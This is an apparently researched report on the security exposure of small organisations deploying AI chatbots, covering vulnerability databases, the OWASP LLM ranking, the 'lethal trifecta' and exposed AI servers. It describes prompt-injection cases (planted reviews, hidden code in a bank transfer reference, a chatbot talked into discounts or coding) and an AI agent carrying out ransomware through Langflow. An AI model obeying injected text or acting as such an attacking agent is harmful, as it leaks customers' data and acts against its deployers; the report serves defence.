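Three studies have measured how competition affects security, though none looked at small deployers or language models. *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) counts data breaches at American hospitals. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) measures how quickly software companies fixed flaws that also affected other companies' products. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) does the same for web browsers.

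| | Data | Main result | Effect of competition on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaynor and colleagues | About 200 breaches in 380 local hospital markets, 2006–2011 | About a quarter fewer breaches in a market with four equal hospitals than in one with five | Worse |
| Arora and colleagues | Software flaws that affected several vendors | Patches arrived 52 days sooner under competition | Better |
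| Jo | 586 browser flaws, 2007–2016 | Patches arrived about 5 days sooner with one competitor fewer | Worse |

Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals with many rivals spend money on things patients can see and neglect data protection, which patients can't see. Their evidence is that hospitals in competitive markets were more likely to train junior doctors and to have links with a medical school. Small organisations could easily do the same by paying to make a chatbot friendlier instead of more secure.

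The main result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers counted all the breaches in each market, and five hospitals have more chances to report a breach than four. If every hospital had the same risk regardless of competition, going from five hospitals to four would still reduce the count by 20%, which is most of the effect. The researchers controlled for the number of hospital beds and the population, but this may not have removed the problem. Comparing individual hospitals avoids it, and when the researchers did that with data on up to 4,040 hospitals, the link with competition was statistically significant in only one of six models, the one with the fewest controls.

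Arora and colleagues separated two reasons for patching quickly. A company might worry that customers will compare it with a rival that has already fixed the same flaw. This effect brought patches forward by 52 days. A company might also worry that any other vendor's patch will reveal the flaw to attackers, even if the two don't compete. This effect brought patches forward by about 24 days. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), also found that both rivals and non-rivals made companies patch faster.

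Jo began with a mathematical model in which browsers are free and users choose between them on security alone. If *n* equal firms compete and have no loyal users, each chooses a level of security proportional to

√(*n* − 1) / *n*

This is 0.5 for two firms and 0.3 for ten, so each of ten firms provides 60% as much security as each of two. With more firms in the market, each has less to gain from improving. A firm with no rivals provides no security, because its users have no other browser to switch to. In this model, security falls as the market grows beyond two firms, even though users can see exactly how secure each browser is.

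Jo's data fit the model, including its prediction that a dominant firm with many loyal users has less reason to patch quickly. But the data cover only one market, where the number of significant browsers ranged from four to eight, and about three-quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer. Jo allowed for a steady trend over time, but other changes at Microsoft during that decade could still explain a five-day difference when the average patch took 100 days. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), reached a similar result with data from 2009 to 2018.

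The two software studies measured different kinds of competition, so they don't necessarily conflict. When several products share a flaw, customers can see which company fixed it first, but an extra browser on the market doesn't give them that comparison. Plugin makers are therefore most likely to compete on security when the same flaw appears in several plugins and somebody publishes a list of which makers have fixed it.

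Deployers would benefit from that competition only through their vendors, and only for flaws that a patch can fix. Customers of small vendors may also wait longer for fixes. Arora and colleagues found that a product with 10% higher sales got its patch about 2.5 days sooner, probably because a company with more customers has more to lose.

Publicity may put more pressure on a vendor than an extra rival does. In Jo's data, companies patched flaws about 50 days sooner when the details became public on schedule. Some of that difference may arise because quick patches led to early publication, since the programmes that supplied the data often published details once a patch was ready. The 24-day effect that Arora and colleagues found is less open to this objection. A plugin maker feels this pressure only if somebody looks for flaws in its product, has a way to report them and eventually makes them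 public.

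## What vulnerability records show about AI products, and what they miss

When someone publicly reports a flaw in a product such as a chatbot plugin, it often gets a vulnerability record, a public entry that names the product and describes the flaw. Most records have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that the maker, its customers and the companies that sell scanning software can tell they mean the same flaw. Researchers and security companies have counted thousands of these records for AI products. The counts are useful to a firm that installs the software they cover, but they can badly mislead a firm like the twelve-person shop, whose assistant may never appear in them.

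### How a flaw gets a record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe a voluntary, international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The program authorises organisations, called CNAs, to assign numbers to these vulnerabilities. Many CNAs are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.

A researcher who finds a flaw normally contacts the supplier first. If the supplier can't be reached or won't request a CVE number, the researcher can apply to MITRE, a US non-profit that acts as the authority of last resort and accepts claims that are new and valid under the rules. The supplier can dispute the record later. In principle anybody can start this process, including a shop owner who notices something odd, but somebody has to show that the flaw is real, and few shop owners could do that.

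GitHub, a website where many developers share code, runs its own database of security advisories. An advisory lists the affected packages (ready-made software that developers build into their own), the affected versions, the flaw's severity, and its type under the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. Many advisories also have a CVE number.

Until April 2026, the US standards agency NIST aimed to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score. It stopped because there were too many. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the numbering authority has supplied one, so a supplier that numbers its own flaws may also be the only one to score them. NIST now prioritises categories such as software that the US government defines as critical, so a plugin used mainly by small shops is unlikely to qualify.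 ITPro reports that NIST admits these criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and invites people to request an analysis by email.

A recorded flaw, an exploited flaw and an incident are three different things. A plugin that accepts forged conversation histories has a flaw, which can have a record even if no attacker has ever used it. The flaw is exploited when somebody uses it against a real website. An incident is an event that harmed somebody or nearly did. One flaw can lead to thousands of incidents or none, and an incident can happen without an attacker or a record. For example, Air Canada's chatbot caused an incident when it misinformed a passenger, but there was no flaw to record.

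### Mostly familiar flaws

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's database for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained terms such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". They found 295, which affected 133 packages. Because a keyword search also catches software that has little to do with language models, they read each package's documentation. They judged that 84 packages existed mainly to run or coordinate language models and 16 were supporting software, such as databases, that is often used with a model. The other 33 had only a weak connection to language models.

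The most common flaws were types that web developers already knew about twenty years ago. Code injection, in which software runs code that an attacker supplied, appeared in 24 advisories. Two closely related kinds of command injection appeared 22 and 19 times, and unsafe deserialisation, in which software loads a data file that can contain hidden code, appeared 22 times. The researchers found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when they collected the data.

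CWE labels describe the mistake in the code, but not how an attacker reaches it. To find out how, the team randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories affecting the first two groups of packages. Two researchers read each one and assigned it every OWASP 2025 risk category that applied. Supply chain problems, meaning flaws introduced through third-party software, appeared in 44 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Allowing for sampling error, prompt injection probably appears in 12% to 24% of the 260.

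Prompt injection was often only the first step. Ten of the 18 advisories also involved excessive agency, and ten involved software that used the model's output without checking it. In one, the attacker's text influenced the arguments that a model passed to a tool, and the software then sent those arguments to a component that executed them. GitHub's form has no field for the model's role. Someone who searches the database for command injection will find such flaws, but will have to read each description to learn that the attacker reached the flaw by manipulating a model.

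### Flaws that need a model's action

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They counted a flaw only if exploiting it required a language model to do something, such as write code or choose a tool.

Two of their examples show the difference between flaws that depend on a model's output and ordinary flaws in AI software. In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could get an agent to write a malicious expression, which the software then evaluated as code. In Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models, a malicious model file could run an attacker's code as soon as somebody loaded it, before the model produced any output.

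The researchers started with the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They looked up each component in three vulnerability databases and found 2,888 vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. Five security researchers independently traced how an attacker would exploit each one, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 2,772 were unrelated to language models and another 75 were in language model software but did not need the model's action, which left 41 that did.

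In 34 of the 41 cases, the model's output became code, a query or an action. The software ran code or an expression that the model had generated in 20 cases and a database query that the model had written in seven. In another seven, the model chose a tool or filled in its arguments. In the remaining seven of the 41, the software displayed or processed the output unsafely.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) were rated critical, the highest severity level. About 20% of the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had the same rating. Ma and colleagues also make comparisons, but their abstract and results section give different figures for the gap, so the raw count is safer to use.

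That count does not mean that half of all prompt injections are critical. With only 41 cases, the true share could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower by chance alone. The mix of flaws that get recorded matters more. If software runs whatever code a model writes, an attacker who controls the model's output may control the whole server, and that flaw would be rated critical however the code got there. A chatbot that can be persuaded to give a discount would be much less severe, and would probably never get a record. Severity ratings also don't measure how often attacks happen.

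These flaws also seem harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI repair agent and model on them. The agents succeeded less often than with conventional flaws, and on average 72.3% of their patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer models are now more capable, so a plugin maker using AI to write patches today may do better.

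The researchers used different denominators, which explains most of the difference between 18 advisories out of 100 and 41 vulnerabilities out of 2,888.

| Records counted | Total | Involving prompt injection or a model's action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, all vulnerabilities in the 230 components | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, only those connected with language models | 116 | 41 | 35% |
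| Earlier collection cited by Ma and colleagues | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |
| Shifat and colleagues, labelled sample | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The two teams also used different criteria. Shifat and colleagues labelled an advisory if prompt injection contributed to the risk, while Ma and colleagues required the model's action to be necessary and left out cases with too little evidence. The reported shares range from 1% to 35%. Neither team counted attacks, so none of these figures measures the share of attacks on AI products that use prompt injection.

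### How many recorded flaws attackers use

The security company Expel was tracking over 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, though this figure is less reliable than it appears.

Expel's closing table attributes it to 33 CVEs in ten products, not to all 1,250 CVEs that Expel tracked. Those ten products account for 62% of the total, or about 775 CVEs. The 33 would be 2.6% of all 1,250.

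The 33 may not be a full count either. Expel gives three CVEs with exploitation evidence for nine of the ten products and six for the tenth, and its article features the same number of CVEs as each product's riskiest. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Expel probably counted only the flaws it had chosen to feature. Its totals also vary within the article, which lists 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

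Expel also uses "evidence" broadly, to include published demonstrations of an attack and scores from EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. One of the 33 had an EPSS score below 1%. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, and an EPSS score is a forecast, so neither shows that an attacker has exploited the flaw.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a stricter source, because the US cyber security agency CISA lists only flaws that attackers have used. Expel found eleven AI-related entries by late August 2026, fewer than one for every hundred CVEs it tracked. Ten dated from March 2026 or later, so the number was growing fast. Six were in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows.

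Even the KEV catalogue doesn't measure the rate of attack. It lists flaws that attackers have used somewhere, but not how many organisations they hit, and it can't list a flaw that has no CVE number. If attackers exploit 4.2% of AI flaws, that doesn't mean a shop has a 4.2% chance of being attacked. The risk could be far higher for a shop that runs Langflow on an open server. The figure doesn't apply to a shop that uses none of the products Expel studied.

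### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP ranks the risks of language model applications by polling practitioners about their concerns. For its 2026 list, it also checked the poll results against records of what had gone wrong. Steve Wilson, who founded the ranking project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

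The project collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 contained enough detail for automated classifiers to sort by type of risk. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of each risk's ranking and the data for one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that they did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The vote and the data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which came second, and agreed closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. They disagreed most about misinformation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the data, and it finished seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, and it kept first place, but on the data alone it would have missed the top ten.

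The records that OWASP (2026) calls "real-world AI security incidents" came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Many are probably not incidents in the ordinary sense, because an entry in a vulnerability database may describe a flaw that nobody ever attacked. A database of harms will naturally contain many false answers, because users and journalists can see those for themselves. Misinformation could therefore rank high partly because it is easy to spot.

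Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for prompt injection's low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells security testing, repeats the argument more confidently, concluding that low counts mean "the defenses are working".

### Does defence explain the low count?

Defence could produce a low count, but so could several other things. For incidents, the number of public records is roughly

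attempts × share that succeed × share that somebody notices × share that somebody records

Good defences reduce the second factor. If few victims notice or report attacks, the third and fourth factors fall instead, and the final number looks the same. The two invented examples below have the same number of attempts.

| | Strong defence, fair reporting | Weak defence, poor reporting |
|---|---|---|
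| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Successful | 100 (0.1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Noticed | 50 (50%) | 500 (5%) |
| Publicly recorded | 5 (10%) | 5 (1%) |

Someone who sees only the five records can't tell the two worlds apart, even though attackers succeed a hundred times as often in the second. OWASP's explanation assumes something like the first world, and OWASP would need evidence about the other rows to support it.

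Model suppliers have made their models much harder to manipulate, and large companies spend money on the problem. OWASP refers to the risk that "mature teams" hold off. But the typical small deployer has no such team and no AI-specific security practices, and injected text often worked when Kaya and colleagues tested small sites' plugins with the models of 2024 and 2025. Defences have probably helped shops less than they have helped banks.

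The GitHub advisories also give reason to doubt that better defences explain why prompt injection ranked low in OWASP's data. Two researchers who read 100 of the advisories by hand found that prompt injection was the third most common risk, but it fell outside the top ten when OWASP's classifiers sorted a larger collection of mostly similar records. If better defences had kept prompt injection out of the databases, it should have been scarce in both. The difference more likely comes from which records each team collected and how it labelled them. For example, a classifier that gives each record a single label might put an attack that began with prompt injection under excessive agency or information disclosure, because that is where the damage happened.

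Vulnerabilities can keep appearing in the databases even when they have a reliable remedy, as SQL injection does. Shifat and colleagues counted 11 cases of it in their AI-related advisories.

#### Hosted and custom-built features

The most likely reason for the missing records is that most deployed chatbots fall outside the system that produces them. CVE numbers exist mainly so that people who run software know when to update it. If a chatbot vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install, so the vendor may see no reason to publish anything. The CVE program's current rules don't exclude cloud services or AI, but they give the numbering authority considerable discretion. Earlier criteria excluded some kinds of cloud service, and the Cloud Security Alliance complained about the exclusion.

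Some suppliers now record more flaws than they have to. SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud decided to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act. The policy doesn't cover less severe flaws, and Google is not a typical chatbot vendor.

Custom-built features are even less likely to have records. Suppose the shop's developer wrote the order lookup, and it lets anyone open any order. The flaw is serious for the shop's customers, but nobody else runs that code, so no other firm needs a warning. The British firm whose chatbot offered 80% off had the same kind of problem. Its failure came from a combination of one firm's instructions, one model and one persistent customer, which doesn't naturally fit in a catalogue of flaws in named products.

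The existing records fit this explanation. Expel tracked 50 CVEs for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and said the exposure was entirely in agent tools such as Claude Code, which users install on their own computers, and not in the model Anthropic hosts. Nearly all the other products in Expel's top ten are open-source software. The pattern in the GitHub advisories is not evidence either way, because that database is designed to cover software packages.

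#### Vendors that nobody can report to

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which are published rules for reporting security flaws. They searched bug bounty platforms (which pay people for finding flaws), the vendors' websites and the wider web. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

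The vendors that did mention AI disagreed about which AI problems to accept in reports. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while only three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Reasons for excluding a type of problem included that it was expected behaviour, that it had no demonstrable impact on security, or that nobody could reproduce it reliably. All three reasons could apply when a user persuades a chatbot to do something it shouldn't. The chatbot is behaving much as language models do, the harm depends on what the customer has connected it to, and the same prompt may not work again.

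If a vendor has no reporting channel, a researcher can still request a CVE from MITRE. But the extra work and the risk of legal trouble will deter some people. Only 18% of policies that did not mention AI promised some protection from legal action to researchers who followed the rules, compared with 67% of policies that mentioned AI.

The makers of small chatbot plugins may be even harder to reach. Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists published by Gartner, a research firm whose customers use the lists to choose what to buy, and such lists probably miss many tiny vendors. The study also left out firms that only install a chatbot on their website, so the 36% is not an estimate for small deployers. Small deployers such as shops are probably no more likely than AI companies to have a page explaining how to report a security flaw.

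Payment also influences which products researchers examine. Forty per cent of the vendors paid for reports of flaws, and Ma and colleagues found their 230 components on a site that exists to pay for such reports. A product with 100 records may have worse code than a product with none, or it may be popular, open to inspection and worth a researcher's time.

#### Attacks that victims miss

Attacks that nobody notices can't be recorded in a database of harms. Vulnerability databases are less affected, because much of their material comes from researchers who look for flaws whether or not anyone has been harmed. Unnoticed attacks can therefore explain only part of OWASP's low count, although they may be the main reason small firms so rarely report attacks.

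#### Easier ways in

Attackers might also not use prompt injection because they have simpler options. Of the six Langflow flaws in the KEV catalogue, Expel describes three as pure authentication gaps, in which the software never checked who was asking it to run code. An attacker who can send a command directly to the server does not need to manipulate a model into sending it. Expel describes nine of the eleven KEV flaws, and none of its descriptions involves manipulating a model.

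The KEV catalogue is good evidence about attackers who break into AI software running on other people's servers, but not about every chatbot. It lists only flaws with CVE numbers, so it would suggest that attackers prefer ordinary flaws even if customers were talking hosted chatbots into discounts every day. Typing into the chat window is probably the easy way for someone to get a cheaper order from a shop.

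Defence, missing records, unnoticed attacks and easier routes may all be part of the explanation, and no one has measured how much each contributes. For small deployers, the absence of records for hosted and custom-built features deserves the most weight, because it follows from how the databases work and requires no assumptions about how attackers or victims behave. OWASP's explanation deserves the least, because it depends on defences that most small firms don't have. OWASP may still be right to rank prompt injection first. The vote reflects what practitioners see in systems that never appear in a public database, although it may also reflect what they hear at conferences. AI security companies also help sponsor the project.

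A better test would be to attack a random sample of live chatbots, with their owners' permission, and count how many attacks succeed. If good defences explain why so few vulnerabilities are recorded, most attacks should fail, even on small firms' websites.

### What a small deployer can infer

The records are directly useful to a firm that runs one of the recorded products on its own server. If an advisory covers its installed version, the firm needs the fixed version, or some other protection if no fix exists. Most recorded flaws are familiar ones, such as missing logins and unsafe handling of input, so an IT provider can deal with many of them without knowing much about language models.

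In most of the 41 flaws that needed a model's action, software turned the model's output into code, a database query or a tool call. This tentatively suggests that a small firm has more reason to worry about an assistant that can act than about one that can only answer. The high rank of excessive agency in both OWASP's vote and its data supports the same inference. However, the 41 cases come from open-source components, so they can't show how often a small firm's assistant would be manipulated.

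An empty search result is much weaker evidence. Suppose the shop's owner finds no CVEs for her chatbot plugin. That would be mildly reassuring if the plugin were a well-known open-source package that researchers had examined for years. If it is a hosted product from a small vendor with no reporting channel, she learns almost nothing, because she would probably have found no CVEs whether the product was safe or not. She would learn more by asking the vendor how to report a flaw and what it did about the last one.

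The records can't show how common prompt injection is among small deployers, so a low count doesn't justify the shop leaving its email tool open to any address. They also can't show whether small organisations are attacked more often than large ones, because a CVE entry lists a product and its versions but not who runs it. The entry for a flaw in Langflow is the same whether the server belongs to a bank or to a charity with four staff.

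## Which organisations are most exposed

Two shops can install the same chatbot plugin and face very different dangers, because one owner has connected it to customers' orders and the other hasn't. Exposure, meaning how likely a successful attack is and how much harm would follow, depends mostly on five things about the deployment:

- who can place text in front of the model
- what private data the model can read
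- what the model can do or send
- how quickly somebody fixes flaws in the software
- how many client organisations share the system

The number of staff affects exposure only indirectly, because a small firm is less likely to have somebody who installs updates or checks permissions.

Owners can easily overlook some of the people who can get text to a model. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of a bank chatbot that could read customer data and trigger actions. The testers hid code in the reference line of a bank transfer. If the recipient then asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the code could run in the recipient's browser and take over the banking session. Anyone who could send a customer money could therefore get text to the chatbot, as could anyone whose invoice the customer uploaded. The bank quickly fixed the flaw.

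### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simple test that covers the first three parts of exposure. Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". He warned against giving an agent all three of these capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
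- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to the data, reads content where the attacker can plant instructions, and can send data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing. The twelve-person shop's assistant meets all three, so the planted-review attack works on it.

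Some tools supply more of the trifecta than their owners realise. Willison points out that an email inbox counts as untrusted content because anybody can write to it. It also holds private messages, so an assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies has the whole trifecta through a single connection. Owners can just as easily miss the ways data can leave. If an assistant can load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, the address itself can contain stolen data.

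Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including some from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a vendor can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several companies. A small firm that connects one company's booking system to another company's mailbox may be the only party that knows both are in use.

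The trifecta is a test for data theft through a model, so an organisation can pass it and still be exposed to other kinds of harm. A chatbot with no private data can offer somebody 80% off, and the vending-machine agent that OpenAI attacked cancelled a customer's order without any data leaving the system. When the attacker is the person chatting, the chatbot's reply also counts as a way for data to leave. If the shop removed its email tool but still let anybody look up any order, a visitor could read a stranger's address in the chat window.

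The trifecta also leaves out the software around the model, and an attacker who can log in to the server does not need to manipulate the model.

### Five deployments compared

The table compares five typical deployments, from least to most exposed. The last column counts only organisations whose data is in a system the deployer runs.

| Deployment | Who can place text | Private data | What it can do or send | How flaws get fixed | Clients sharing it |
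|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff drafting tool | Staff, and authors of documents they paste in | Whatever staff paste in | Shows a draft to an employee | Supplier updates it | None |
| Question-answering chatbot | Any visitor | None, if it reads only public pages | Replies to visitors | Vendor updates it, or the owner does if self-hosted | None |
| The shop's assistant | Any visitor or reviewer | Every order | Looks up orders, emails transcripts | Vendor fixes the software; owner has to fix the permissions | None |
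| Self-hosted agent builder open to the internet | Anybody who finds the server | Files, databases and access keys on the server | Runs code, calls connected services | Owner has to install each update | None |
| Small vendor serving many clients | Every client's staff, visitors and documents | Every client's data | Whatever clients have switched on | Vendor, once for everybody | All of them |

The drafting tool comes first, as the least exposed, because outsiders can't talk to it and an employee reads its output before using it. It may still hold more sensitive data than the public chatbot, so a firm whose staff paste in medical records could reasonably swap the first two rows. If staff connect the tool to the company mailbox and let it send replies, it becomes an agent and belongs much further down.

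Strangers can gain little by manipulating a question-answering chatbot that only reads public pages, but its owner may still have to pay for their use of it. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"), reports a demonstration in Prague by the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso. A comics shop's chatbot refused when Alonso asked for help with programming, but wrote the code when he presented the request as part of choosing a comic. Alonso then outlined how someone could offer a chatbot like this to others as a general AI service, while the shop pays the model's supplier for every answer.

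The shop's assistant ranks higher because a successful attack on it hurts customers. An open agent builder ranks higher still, because a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole server without having to manipulate a model. Attackers can also search the internet for such servers automatically, whereas they have to visit the shop's website and experiment with its assistant.

The vendor comes last because one failure can affect every client. Suppose a serious failure costs a shop and its customers £160,000, as in the earlier budget example. If a vendor keeps the data of 300 such shops in one database, even a 1% chance of a break-in each year gives an expected loss of 300 × £160,000 × 1%, or £480,000. A shop that runs its own assistant with a 10% chance of failure has an expected loss of £16,000.

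Each of the vendor's clients accounts for only £1,600 of the £480,000, so each is better off than it would be alone. A shop can therefore be right to choose a vendor, even though the vendor is the most exposed organisation in the table, but only if the vendor's security is much better than the shop's own. Some small vendors fall well short of that. If the table ranked organisations by likelihood alone, the open agent builder would come last.

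### Servers that anybody can reach

Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows, has had several security flaws. Some let strangers run code without logging in. Expel describes another that let any logged-in user run a workflow belonging to someone else, which is particularly dangerous for a vendor that hosts several clients on one Langflow server.

Owners have very little time to react to a newly published flaw. A critical Langflow flaw became public on 17 March 2026, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers exploited it within 20 hours on honeypots, decoy servers that the security company runs to observe attackers. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that attackers first stole sensitive data just under 25 hours after the flaw became public.

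Applying security updates within 14 days, which is stricter than most UK businesses' policy, would have been far too slow here. A firm that took the full 14 days would have left its server vulnerable for about 13 days after the attacks began. A firm that updates on the first of each month would wait about 15 days on average, and up to a month.

One update isn't enough either. Langflow versions 1.9.0, 1.9.2 and 1.10.1 fixed successive flaws. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using another flaw that let them run code without logging in. Version 1.13.0, released in November, fixed two more critical flaws, one of which let attackers bypass the login (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026). An owner who updated in the spring but not again would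 have been vulnerable by the autumn.

Attackers also keep trying old flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) tracks a Langflow flaw that became public in April 2025 and entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws a month later. Posts collected on the page show an attacker still trying it on a decoy in November 2026, looking for keys to AI services. An attempt takes almost no effort, so this doesn't prove that many servers remain unpatched, but it does mean any unpatched server is likely to be found eventually.

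Automation also weakens the argument that a small firm isn't worth an attacker's time, because an attacker who has an agent do the work needs a smaller payoff from each victim to make a profit. *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (Riley, 2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent got in through Langflow. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) calls the campaign JadePuffer.

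Flowise, a similar tool for building agents, has had the same problem, though it developed more slowly. Its maker fixed a critical flaw in September 2025, more than six months before the first known attacks, SecurityWeek reports. The security company VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers exposed to the internet, but it is unclear how many still ran a vulnerable version. Flowise also used to have its login turned off by default, according to Expel.

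Attackers can get into some tools without exploiting a software flaw. Ollama lets an organisation run language models on its own computers, and Expel lists the lack of a default login among its weaknesses. In late 2024, Trend Micro found more than 3,000 Ollama servers that were completely open and only eight that required authentication. Outsiders could copy, replace or delete the models, or use them at the owner's expense. These figures are two years old, and Trend Micro thought they were probably too low at the time.

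Chroma is a database that stores documents for retrieval, so it often contains the material a chatbot uses to answer questions. UpGuard (2025) searched the internet in April 2025 and found 1,170 Chroma databases. Anyone could retrieve data from 406 of them, or about a third. Authentication was off by default, although Chroma's developers told users in the documentation to turn it on before putting a database on a public network.

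Most of the 406 open databases contained little of value, because their owners seemed to be trying Chroma out. Some did appear to supply working chatbots, including several with details of flats and hotel rooms for rent in and around India, but that information was meant to be public. Another, which appeared to belong to a service for online shops, held records of customer support chats. The count of open databases therefore overstates how many organisations leaked private information, though it may understate the danger to their chatbots. Outsiders who can also write to a database can replace a shop's returns policy or plant instructions without having to post a review.

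Other searches have found more sensitive material. BetaNews' *Publicly available GenAI development apps open to exploitation* reports that the company Legit Security found corporate or private data on 30 open servers running databases of this kind. The data included company emails, customers' personal details, financial records and CVs. Some of it belonged to firms outside the AI industry, in engineering services, fashion and industrial equipment.

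These counts don't show how many of the servers belong to small organisations, because a scan finds only an internet address and a version number. A server could belong to a charity or a university, or be a forgotten experiment at a bank. VulnCheck noted that large corporations use Flowise too.

### Vendors that hold many clients' data

UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) traced one open Chroma database to My Jedai, a Russian company that says its customers can build their own chatbots in five minutes. My Jedai is registered as a microenterprise, which UpGuard says means it has fewer than 15 staff. The database contained 341 collections of documents, each of which could supply a different chatbot.

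Much of the material was harmless, such as web pages about relationships and mystical writing about elves. But customers had also uploaded internal support chats containing names and links to their development systems. One collection contained survey answers and email addresses from 571 designers who took part in a programme run by Canva, an Australian design company with about 5,000 staff. UpGuard could not explain how the survey had reached My Jedai.

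This data was exposed because the database had no effective login, not because anyone had manipulated a chatbot. My Jedai secured the database within a day of hearing from UpGuard, faster than many large companies would manage, and the fix protected every client at once.

The case also shows why an organisation's own size is a poor guide to its exposure. The designers had given their answers to a large company, but a tiny company they had probably never heard of left them unsecured. A charity's donor list could be exposed in the same way if a volunteer uploaded it to a chatbot service.

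Paradox.ai is a much better-known case, but it wasn't a small organisation. It makes Olivia, a hiring chatbot that most McDonald's franchisees in the United States used to screen applicants. In August 2025, the software company Workday agreed to buy the company for $1 billion, according to Orrick's *AI-Powered Talent Acquisition* (2025).

A few weeks before that deal, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours testing the system, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh. They first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia, but it failed, apparently because Olivia could give only prepared answers. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and entered 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant.

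From there the researchers could see how the system fetched an applicant's record. Each record had a number, and when they changed the number, the system returned somebody else's details. The numbers went up to about 64 million. The researchers found no security contact, so they had to email people at random to report the problem.

Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the chat records contained no personal information, that the researchers viewed the details of five candidates, and that nobody else had used the account since 2019. The company fixed both flaws within hours. The update is consistent with what the researchers reported if 64 million is the number of records that were accessible rather than the number of people whose details anybody saw.

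A small deployer that asked only whether Paradox.ai had passed a security audit could have received a truthful yes without learning of these weaknesses. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company had passed two demanding audits by February 2019, and that its yearly penetration tests had not picked up the old test account. Malware had also stolen passwords from a developer's computer in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several very large clients, although Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company said it had not held contractors to its own standards at the time of the 2019 audits.

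Jack & Jill, a recruitment startup, is probably closer in size to the small vendor in the comparison. *AI vs AI*, by the security startup CodeWall, reports that 49,000 candidates had spoken to Jack & Jill's AI and that hundreds of companies used it. CodeWall ran its own AI agent against the platform, and within an hour the agent had combined four apparently harmless bugs into a way to take over any client company's account. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a dramatic result. Still, the case illustrates how sharing a platform increases the harm, because one chain of bugs exposed every client's account.

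A small firm that has an AI code generator write its customer portal can end up letting customers see each other's records. The login page may work even though the software behind it never checks who owns each record. A business owner who can't read the code is unlikely to notice, because customers who follow the normal links see only their own data.

### Customer service chatbots

Security researchers have found several real chatbots with the weaknesses of the twelve-person shop's assistant. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case in which a public chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. A visitor could get the email address and then the full delivery address on an order, or the details of several orders at once. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited how many a visitor could try, so strangers could easily search other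 customers' data.

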